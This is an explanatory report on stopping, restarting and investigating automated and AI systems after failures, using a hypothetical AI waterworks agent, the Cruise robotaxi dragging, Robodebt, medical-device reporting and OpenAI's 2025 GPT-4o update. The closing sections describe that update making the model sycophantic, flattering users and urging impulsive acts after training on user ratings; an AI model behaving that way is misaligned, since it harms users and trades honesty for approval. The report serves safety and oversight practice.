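The condition about the stop itself comes from the Salem nuclear plant. The NRC wanted operators to understand fully, before restarting, what caused an unplanned shutdown and how the safety equipment responded. That review would have exposed Salem's jammed breakers before the second failure.

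Having someone other than the operator approve a restart makes it harder for colleagues to pressure an anxious operator into undoing the stop. The approver must still hear what the operator saw, and should not be the manager whose budget is hurt while the agent is off. Gulf News recommends deciding before any incident who will approve a restart.

Restarting in stages, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, limits the harm if the repair was wrong. NIST advises organisations to set criteria for returning updated components to service and to retire any that can't meet them, in guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*.

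### Pressure to restart early

Managers may be tempted to restart a system too soon because they can see the cost of keeping it stopped every hour but may not see a remaining fault. Salem was starting up again within three days with its automatic shutdown still broken. Managers at a waterworks may face the same temptation if the fallback needs extra staff or uses more chemical.

A comfortable fallback is the best protection, because it lets people wait before restarting the agent. Gulf News reports that under OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A restart needs a similar default, so whoever wants the agent back must show that it meets the conditions. Keeping it off should not require proof that it is still dangerous. But a fallback has its own risks, so the works should review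 the decision on a fixed date instead of leaving the agent off by neglect.

### When nobody finds the cause

An AI agent may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may never reproduce the fault. A week without a failure is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Suppose the agent failed once in 90 days. If nothing has changed and failures are equally likely on any day, the chance of a week without a failure is about 93 per cent. By the rule of three, investigators would need about 270 days without a failure to say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate had fallen below one in 90 days.

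Few organisations will wait that long, so they have to contain the fault. The works could give the agent fewer permissions, put a physical cap on the dose, or return to an earlier version with a longer track record. If none of these would prevent a repeat of a Catastrophic harm, the agent should stay off. The works should enter "cause unknown" in the incident record, because a convenient guess such as "sensor error" would end the search for the cause.

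### The waterworks' test plan

The works adopts this plan, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Test | How often | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip, using a bottled sample with too much disinfectant | Monthly | The conventional controller has the pump within 6 minutes | It takes longer, or anyone has to help |
| Emergency button, with the login service and network disconnected | Monthly | The gateway closes within 5 seconds and the pump switches within 1 minute | Either is late, or any order or message gets out afterwards |
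| All agents together, with 20 dummy texts and one dummy order waiting | Every three months, and after each update | Outside logs show no activity for 24 hours | One action gets out, a log is missing, or the gateway blocks an agent that nobody had listed |
| Conventional controller, dosing the town's water for 24 hours | Every three months | Disinfectant stays between 0.5 and 1.2 units | Any confirmed reading is outside that range |
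| Customer warning, sent to staff phones with the agent off | Twice a year, once at night | The warning goes out within 25 minutes of the simulated fault | It goes out later or doesn't reach every phone |
| Outlet valve | Partial movement monthly, full closure yearly | The valve moves freely; when it closes, the reserve tank loses no more than a sixth of its water in an hour | The valve sticks or leaks, or the tank empties faster |

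If a test of the dosing stop fails, the conventional controller keeps the pump until staff have repaired the stop and repeated the test.

After a real overdose, the head of water quality decides whether the agent may return. For the first seven days it only calculates doses while the conventional controller runs the pump. If its doses stay within 5 per cent of the controller's, it may run the pump during the day for two weeks. Separate equipment keeps the dose within 10 per cent of the controller's, and the trip acts at 2 units instead of the usual 5. A buyer approves every order throughout, and the duty manager releases every message. If the trip acts at any point, the agent starts again from the first day.

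## Finding and helping the people hurt in one failure

The waterworks may restart its agent only when the people affected are protected, so someone has to identify them. The search must cover every exposed person, meaning anyone the failure could have reached, whether or not they have been harmed. This usually requires a look-back, which is a search of past records for exposed people. People in immediate danger need help before that search begins.

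### Who does what, and by when

The deadlines below are suggestions for a failure that could seriously injure someone. Slower harms allow more time for most steps, but not for the first two.

| Step | Who does it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check whether anyone is in immediate danger, and hold the system still until the answer is clear | The person supervising the system | Before it moves or acts again |
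| 2. Get help | The same person, or anyone nearer | At once, without waiting for proof of injury |
| 3. Preserve the records | The technical lead | Within an hour, and before any repair |
| 4. Fix the start and end of the failure | An engineer, with a second to check | First estimate within an hour, corrected within a day |
| 5. List every exposed person | Customer staff, with someone who knows the area or the caseload | First list the same day |
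| 6. Contact them | Customer staff, using advice from the health authority | People in danger at once, everyone else within two days |
| 7. Examine or screen them | Doctors, or caseworkers if the harm is a wrong decision | Urgent cases the same day |
| 8. Reverse wrong decisions | A caseworker with the power to do it | Urgent cases the same day, the rest within a month |
| 9. Offer a remedy | A senior manager who does not run the system | Urgent costs within a week, the rest when the losses are known |
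| 10. Look for delayed effects | A named person, with medical advice | Until a date that the doctors set |

The steps overlap. Staff should warn the people they already know about while colleagues are still compiling the list. One person should lead the whole response, because facts can get lost whenever one team hands over to another.

Step 4 determines the length of the list. A cautious engineer counts from the last moment when there is evidence that the system worked properly, rather than from the first alarm, and stops at the first moment when both the system and whatever it affected are known to be right again. If a sensor passed a check on Monday and failed one on Friday, the engineer assumes the failure began on Monday until better evidence turns up.

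### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. The following January, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car had done. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

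The car was empty and had no safety driver. Times in this table are in seconds before or after it hit the woman.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car's sensors detect the woman, and its software tracks her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane and enters the next one, where oncoming traffic soon blocks her way |
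| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
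| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it planned only for collisions involving its own car. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it braked because something was in the road ahead.

At the moment of impact, the software misjudged where the car had been hit, and this mistake led to the dragging. It used the last position it had for the object. By then the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.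 The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented this. Exponent explains that the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a person when it chose its response to a collision. It was therefore already responding as if the car might have hit someone, but the car still drove on because the software had the wrong location for the impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

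Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but its own calculation shows that the car could have avoided it if it had commanded braking the instant the woman landed in its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crossing. The second movement is much harder to defend. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

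### Checking for people before the next manoeuvre

The software used the place of impact as a proxy for whether someone was hurt. Such a proxy can be good enough for choosing how hard to brake, but not for deciding to drive on, because a mistake can mean dragging someone.

A system that may have hit a person should stay still until someone has established where that person is. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not try to move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under it, is unambiguous. The wait can be short. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A ten-second pause would probably have given them the chance to keep it stopped.

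A car that waits where it stopped can obstruct traffic, and Cruise had been under pressure over cars that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman (2024) suggests in a second article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, that this criticism may have led the company to program an immediate pull-over, though the public version of the investigation gives no reason. Blocking a lane is still far less harmful than crushing a pedestrian. The decision is harder when staying put is also dangerous, for example if the car is on fire. Even then, someone should look underneath before it moves, if there is any time to do so.

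The same check applies to systems other than vehicles. Suppose the waterworks has sent out overdosed water and plans to open hydrants to flush the main. If the hydrants are beyond the first homes, the extra flow will carry the overdosed water to those homes sooner. A benefits agency that finds a fault in its debt calculations should stop collecting the debts before it starts correcting them.

Emergency help must not depend on a bystander happening to call. After the Cruise collision, a bystander called emergency services at about the two-minute mark, and crews arrived within eight minutes of the collision. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. The company's staff should have called even if someone else already had, since a duplicate call does little harm.

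### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Information about the dragging took hours to reach the people who needed it. Cruise first classed the collision as minor, and raised it to major two hours later. Its response plan went unused because, as one employee told Quinn Emanuel, it was "too manually intensive". The complete video was ready at 02:14, but the company's system notified no one until 06:28, when it had processed all the car's other data. An engineer had worked out what happened by 03:45 and told colleagues.

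More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators later that morning. Senior staff had decided to play the video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems interrupted it. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the presenter paused the video at the point of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written report left out the dragging. So did a report a week later, which stated that there were no updates. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended before the dragging.

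Only the city's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video clearly that day, and they asked about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then halted driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems to correct the software. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. The injured woman survived and reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

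Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and coordination, including the lack of any "captain of the ship", and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

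A company's lawyers and press officers naturally focus on who was to blame. At Cruise they were intent on showing that the Nissan had caused the accident, which was true of the first impact but had no bearing on the dragging. The person leading the response should keep a separate written account of what happened to each injured person and give it to everyone who speaks for the company.

### Robodebt: a look-back that came years late

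The Cruise collision had one victim, who was easy to find because she was under the car. A system that makes wrong decisions can harm hundreds of thousands of people across a country, and its operator then has to find them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation rather than AI, but the operator of an AI system that wrongly decided benefit claims would face the same search.

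From 2015 the scheme compared the income people reported while on benefits with the yearly income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000, so that person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. People received a debt if they could not disprove the figure, which often required payslips from years before.

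Complaints reached the newspapers around the end of 2016, and volunteers began collecting people's accounts online. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, and the rulings were not published, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. She had learned of it when the government took her tax refund.

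The agency then searched its records by how each debt had been calculated. In May 2020 the government announced refunds on 470,000 debts that relied wholly or partly on averaged income. Payments began that July, about three and a half years after the complaints became public. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, it put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement provided A$112 million in addition to the refunds and cancelled debts.

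The agency could probably have begun the same search in 2017, because a ruling that the method was wrong applied to everyone whose debt had been calculated with it. A single confirmed error should always prompt a search for others who were treated the same way. Waiting for individual complaints favours people with the time, confidence and paperwork to make them.

Repayment also did not make up for much of the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their alleged debts. Others had lived for years with anxiety and calls from debt collectors. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a general compensation scheme impractical because the effects on people varied so much. In September 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the victims'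 lawyers used evidence from the commission to challenge the first settlement.

An agency in this position should at least send each person a letter saying plainly that the debt was wrong and that the agency made the mistake, because some people will have believed for years that they had cheated.

### The records that make a look-back possible

Six items for each action are the minimum:

| Record | What it shows |
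|---|---|
| Person or case number | Whom to contact |
| Time | Whether the action fell between the start and end of the failure |
| System version | Whether the faulty version was running |
| Input | What the system was given, so that someone can work out the right answer |
| Output | What the system decided or ordered |
| Action taken | Whether anyone carried it out, and what reached the person |

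Leaving out any of these makes the search slower or wider. Without the version, staff have to check everyone who dealt with the system while any version was in use. Without the action taken, they can't tell a refusal that a caseworker overruled from one that left a family unable to pay its rent. For Robodebt, how the agency had calculated each debt was important because the amount alone would not have shown which debts were unsound.

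Tartaro, in *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, adapts an international standard on product recalls to AI. He advises organisations to make sure they can quickly identify every place where a system is used, who is responsible for it there, and which users it affected. This is sound, but "users" is too narrow because it leaves out people like the woman in San Francisco, who had never used the taxi that ran her over.

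These records conflict with data minimisation, the rule in EU data protection law that an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A log of every input to a benefits program would describe the health, income and family life of everyone who applied, and a thief could do great damage with it. Deleting the log after a few weeks would protect privacy but make many victims impossible to find.

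Keeping the records in separate places often reduces the conflict. The works can log the time and amount of each dose without names, while a separate list shows which addresses are in which zone. Staff combine the two only after a failure, with a manager's approval and a record of who looked. A benefits agency can similarly store a case number in the program's log and keep the names elsewhere.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for a look-back on Robodebt, where the refunds covered debts from several years earlier. A better limit is the longest time the harm could reasonably take to surface, plus the time for a person to challenge it, after which the organisation should delete the logs. Whatever period it chooses, it needs a way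 to suspend deletion within an hour of a failure.

Privacy rules can also slow the response. A contractor at the Cruise collision photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman. The pictures did not reach the company's database until about 02:20. A channel limited to the few people running the response would have protected her without the delay.

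### People missing from the list

A customer list includes the people who pay but usually omits their children, lodgers and guests, and anyone who was only passing through. To find them, staff have to ask who was there, or who depended on the person named in the record. For instance, when a program wrongly stops a parent's benefit, the children are at risk too.

Some people can't or won't complain. Babies and unconscious patients can't describe a symptom. A person with dementia may forget it, and a migrant without papers may avoid anything that looks official. Others don't know that a computer was involved, so they blame themselves or bad luck. Silence from these groups doesn't show that they are well. The works should reach them through people they already deal with, such as nurses, schools, care homes, hostels and interpreters. It should also check for deaths, because a list based on replies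 will leave out people who died.

### Notices and screening

A vague warning to everyone can do harm. If the works told all 60,000 residents that "some water may have been affected", surgeries would fill with healthy people and the sick would wait longer. A useful notice gives the streets and times affected, what to do now, which symptoms need a doctor, and a number to call. People outside the area will hear about the problem from neighbours, so the works should also send them a short message that their water is unaffected.

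How sure an organization should be before it warns people depends on what it is asking them to do. Drinking bottled water for an afternoon is cheap and harmless, so a waterworks can issue that warning on a suspicion. Stopping a medicine could injure patients, so a hospital needs to get medical advice quickly before telling them to stop.

Screening people without symptoms involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 50 of 5,000 exposed people are hurt, and a test detects 90 per cent of the injuries but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Testing everyone would find 45 of the injured and wrongly alarm about 248 others, so only 15 per cent of the positive results would be correct.

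If doctors instead tested only the 500 people with the greatest exposure, 40 of whom were hurt, they would find 36 of them and falsely alarm 23 others. They would also miss 14 injured people instead of 5. Wider testing is worth the false alarms if the injury is serious and early treatment helps. If no treatment exists, wider testing may only frighten people. Doctors should choose how widely to test, and the organisation that caused the failure should pay for whatever they decide.

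### The waterworks' exposure list

In this example, which is again invented, the overdose happens before the works has fitted its independent instrument. The agent overdoses the water from 08:00 until 09:00, when an operator notices and hands the pump to the conventional controller. The first tap is 40 minutes away, but other taps are much further. For each zone, the works calculates:

exposure begins = start of overdose + shortest travel time

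exposure ends = end of overdose + longest travel time

| Zone | Travel time from the works | Overdosed water could be at the tap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 to 70 minutes | 08:40 to 10:10 |
| 2 | 60 to 100 minutes | 09:00 to 10:40 |
| 3 | 90 to 150 minutes | 09:30 to 11:30 |
| 4, through a storage tank | 3 to 12 hours | 11:00 to 21:00 |
| 5 to 12 | On a separate tank, filled the night before and closed all day | Never |

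Each zone has 5,000 people in 2,000 households, so the first list has 8,000 households. At 09:05 the duty manager texts all of them not to drink the water. People in zone 1 may already have been drinking the overdosed water for 25 minutes, but it won't reach zone 3 for another 25 minutes. At 09:20 staff close the inlet to zone 4's tank, which the overdosed water would have reached at 09:40. A sample confirms that the tank is clean, so the works tells zone 4 that its water is safe and takes its households off the list, leaving 6,000.

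The list has 6,000 names for 15,000 people. Customer staff add a school and a care home in zone 1, the patients who have dialysis at home, and a railway station with a drinking fountain. By noon the phone company has confirmed delivery of 5,400 texts. By eight in the evening, staff have knocked on the doors of the other 600 customers. Nobody answers at 80 of them, so staff leave a card and return the next day.

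The health authority advises examining anyone with vomiting or a painful throat, but not testing people who feel well. Nine people see a doctor, and three of them spend a night in hospital. The works pays their costs within the week and calls them again after a month. It also asks local doctors to report similar cases for six weeks.

On the third day a doctor in another town reports a patient with a burned throat who has never lived in any of the 12 zones. She had been at a wedding in zone 9, where the water was fine. The caterer had filled the drinks urns at 09:10 in his kitchen in zone 2. He had received the warning on his phone a few minutes earlier but didn't read it until the evening. The works gets the guest list from the couple and starts calling the other 85 people on it.

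## Detecting harm that shows only across many people

The wedding guest's doctor reported her case because a burned throat is unusual. If the water had been only slightly too strong, she might have had an itchy rash, blamed a new soap and told nobody. Two hundred other people might have done the same, and the works would have had no reason to search its records. Some failures produce no case that looks wrong by itself, so an organisation can find them only by counting outcomes across many people.

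Even an expert may be unable to recognise such a failure from a single case. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because 20 of every 100 patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if 100 patients are given that estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the device. None of the 70 healthy patients would have had grounds to report a malfunction.

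### Six places to look

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Problems that people notice and blame on the organisation | Harm they don't notice or blame on something else |
| Appeals | Wrong decisions, each confirmed by someone independent | People who accept a wrong refusal, and mistakes in a person's favour |
| Staff reports | Odd behaviour and near misses, sometimes before any harm | Harm that staff have come to see as normal |
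| Outcome data, such as later illness or evictions | Harm that nobody reported | Outcomes that nobody records, and the cause |
| Review of a sample of cases | Mistakes that nobody noticed, and roughly how common they are | Rare mistakes, and harm that isn't in the file |
| Outside registers, such as hospital and death records | Harm that appears after the organisation loses contact | Recent harm, because registers are slow, and mild harm |

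Appeal numbers are easy to misread. If a program wrongly refuses 100 people, and 20 of them appeal and 15 win, the agency learns of only 15 of the 100 mistakes. If a longer form then discourages half of those who would have appealed, the agency will learn of even fewer, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

A random sample avoids this problem because it includes people who never objected, but it is poor at finding rare mistakes. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no wrong decisions.

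### How much voluntary reporting misses

Medicine has the best evidence on how many harms go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study made it possible to compare the harmful drug reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to an official system. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

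Serious harm went unreported almost as often. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95 per cent for serious reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4 per cent had reached the national monitoring programme. But it also cites an Australian hospital that had reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions, so multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor would not reliably estimate the true number of cases.

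A low reporting rate also makes trends unreliable. If 1,000 people have a reaction each year and 6 per cent of the cases are reported, the regulator receives 60 reports. If a television programme raises the rate to 12 per cent, the regulator receives 120 reports, even though the number of reactions has not changed.

*‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 adult patients, who were admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search completed patient records for clues such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result. When they find a clue, they check whether medical care injured the patient, and a doctor must confirm the finding.

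| Method | Injuries found | Share of the 393 found in total |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90 per cent |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 9 per cent |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1 per cent |

At one of the hospitals, a team also reviewed everything available about each patient, and the researchers judged the methods against that review. The trigger tool identified 94.9 per cent of the patients with at least one injury, the discharge codes 5.8 per cent and the voluntary reports none. A broader search of the codes identified 46.6 per cent but wrongly flagged about one in ten uninjured patients.

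These hospitals had unusually well-developed safety programmes, so the failure of voluntary reports is hard to blame on neglect. The trigger tool also misses some harm, because reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. Classen and colleagues did not judge which injuries were preventable, so the 393 injuries cannot all be counted as mistakes. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, a paper on developing a similar tool, cites a 2016 review with a slightly higher figure, which concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4 per cent of what trigger-based review finds.

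Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that US federal inspectors found 299 harmful events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of them, down from 86 per cent in the inspectors' 2012 report. The inspectors' summary, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, explains that staff often did not regard an event as harm because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record.

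An organisation that uses AI to make decisions could copy the trigger method. A benefits agency might pull a claimant's file whenever the claimant reapplies within a month, receives an emergency payment or has a decision overruled by a caseworker. A reviewer would then check whether the AI system had made a mistake.

### Reports about AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and patients and doctors can do so voluntarily. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98 per cent of these, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. The makers of those products may have reported more conscientiously than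 others, so the products were not necessarily the most dangerous.

None of the reports recorded where the event took place, 73 per cent did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 per cent had no date. According to both reports classed as deaths, the device was not to blame. In another report, the manufacturer had recorded an injury after a heart scan missed a problem, but after investigating, it attributed the mistake to a human analyst.

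It is often impossible to tell whether the AI had anything to do with an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, a 2024 study of 429 reports, found that 25.2 per cent were potentially related to AI and 34.5 per cent contained too little information to tell. An earlier analysis of 266 events, summarised in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, attributed 82 per cent to problems in acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11 per cent involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Mistakes in using the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients than of all events.

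The database can also lack reports about a device with a known fault. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from 18 European countries. They matched the records by name, so they may have missed some, and a recall can come before anyone is hurt. Reports were still useful when they existed, since 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7 per cent of those that appeared in neither.

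Manufacturers are partly responsible for the undercounting of harm. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, November 2026) reports on a study that put the undercount for medical devices in general at at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information.

### Comparing one product's reports with the rest

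Drug regulators rarely know how many people took a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes harm. They can still use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about the drug.

In this invented example, a national regulator collects complaints from every waterworks in the country. Twenty works use the same AI dosing agent.

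| | Complaints about illness | Other complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with the agent | a = 24 | b = 176 | 200 |
| Other works | c = 90 | d = 2,910 | 3,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (24 / 200) ÷ (90 / 3,000) = 0.12 ÷ 0.03 = 4

Illness makes up four times as large a share of complaints at works with the agent as at other works. Regulators commonly look into a product when this ratio is at least 2, there are three or more reports, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.1, so the regulator should investigate. The 20 works have received about one illness complaint each, so none could have found the pattern alone.

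The ratio compares shares of reports rather than risks, so unrelated complaints can hide a real problem. If the works with the agent raised their prices and received another 800 complaints about bills, illness would make up only 24 of their 1,000 complaints. The ratio would drop to 0.8 even though just as many people were ill. The regulator can avoid this by leaving billing complaints out of both groups.

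It also needs a varied comparison group. Nearly all the AI reports in MAUDE come from a handful of products, so comparing one of them with "other AI devices" would mostly mean comparing it with two or three products that do different jobs.

### Why a rise in reports does not prove the cause

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a seemingly alarming rise in reports of problems with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the device's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, one of them of an injury. Its maker announced the addition of machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people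 were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk in each operation may not have changed. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew the software was new. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change. Comparing hospitals that installed the new software at different times would also help, because publicity would not easily explain a rise that followed each installation.

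The investigator should also re-examine individual cases. An error in an instrument's recorded position that only the new software could produce would be much stronger evidence than the count.

### When the average improves but one group suffers

An invented benefits program handles 10,000 claims, 500 of them from people who need an interpreter. Its provider releases an update.

| Group | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
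|---|---|---|
| 9,500 other claimants | 475 (5 per cent) | 285 (3 per cent) |
| 500 claimants with an interpreter | 25 (5 per cent) | 100 (20 per cent) |
| Everyone | 500 (5 per cent) | 385 (3.85 per cent) |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would think the update had gone well, even though it quadrupled the error rate for people who already find it hard to complain. A random sample of 200 claims probably wouldn't reveal the problem. It would contain about 10 claims with an interpreter and perhaps two mistakes among them, which could easily be chance. Reviewing 100 claims from each group would be more informative, because the reviewer could expect about 20 mistakes in the claims with an interpreter and 3 in the others.

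Some harm from medical AI shows only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. Paler patients would receive far more false alarms, for no medical reason. The FDA's reporting system cannot track such differences. To find them, someone has to compare results across groups, which requires the manufacturer or the hospital to know which group each patient belongs to.

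Checking many groups creates false alarms. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, an agency that examines 20 groups should expect about one apparent problem even if the program treats everyone alike. The agency should choose the most important groups in advance and check any surprising result on new cases.

### A chatbot that people liked too much

Complaints are especially weak evidence of harm when people enjoy what is harming them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

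OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared it with the old model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user test and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

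User ratings had probably helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A test that then asked users which model they preferred probably had a similar bias, since users may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages them to make a rash decision.

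The release was complete on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. The company had therefore defined the fault without testing for it. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

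### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 the company published figures on a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of people active in a given week whose conversations contain certain warning signs:

- 0.07 per cent show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
- 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
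- 0.15 per cent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that spring, gave the company's weekly users as 500 million. Of that number, 0.07 per cent is 350,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 750,000.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. It warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improved. The publication gives no error rates for the detection system, so outsiders cannot judge how far off the estimates might be.

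The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some people in any large population will be suicidal in a given week. We can't distinguish these possibilities using a single set of percentages, with no earlier figures and no comparison with similar people who don't use the product. If OpenAI still has suitable records from the April update, it could learn more by checking whether warning signs became more common among people who received the sycophantic model, compared with those still using the old one.

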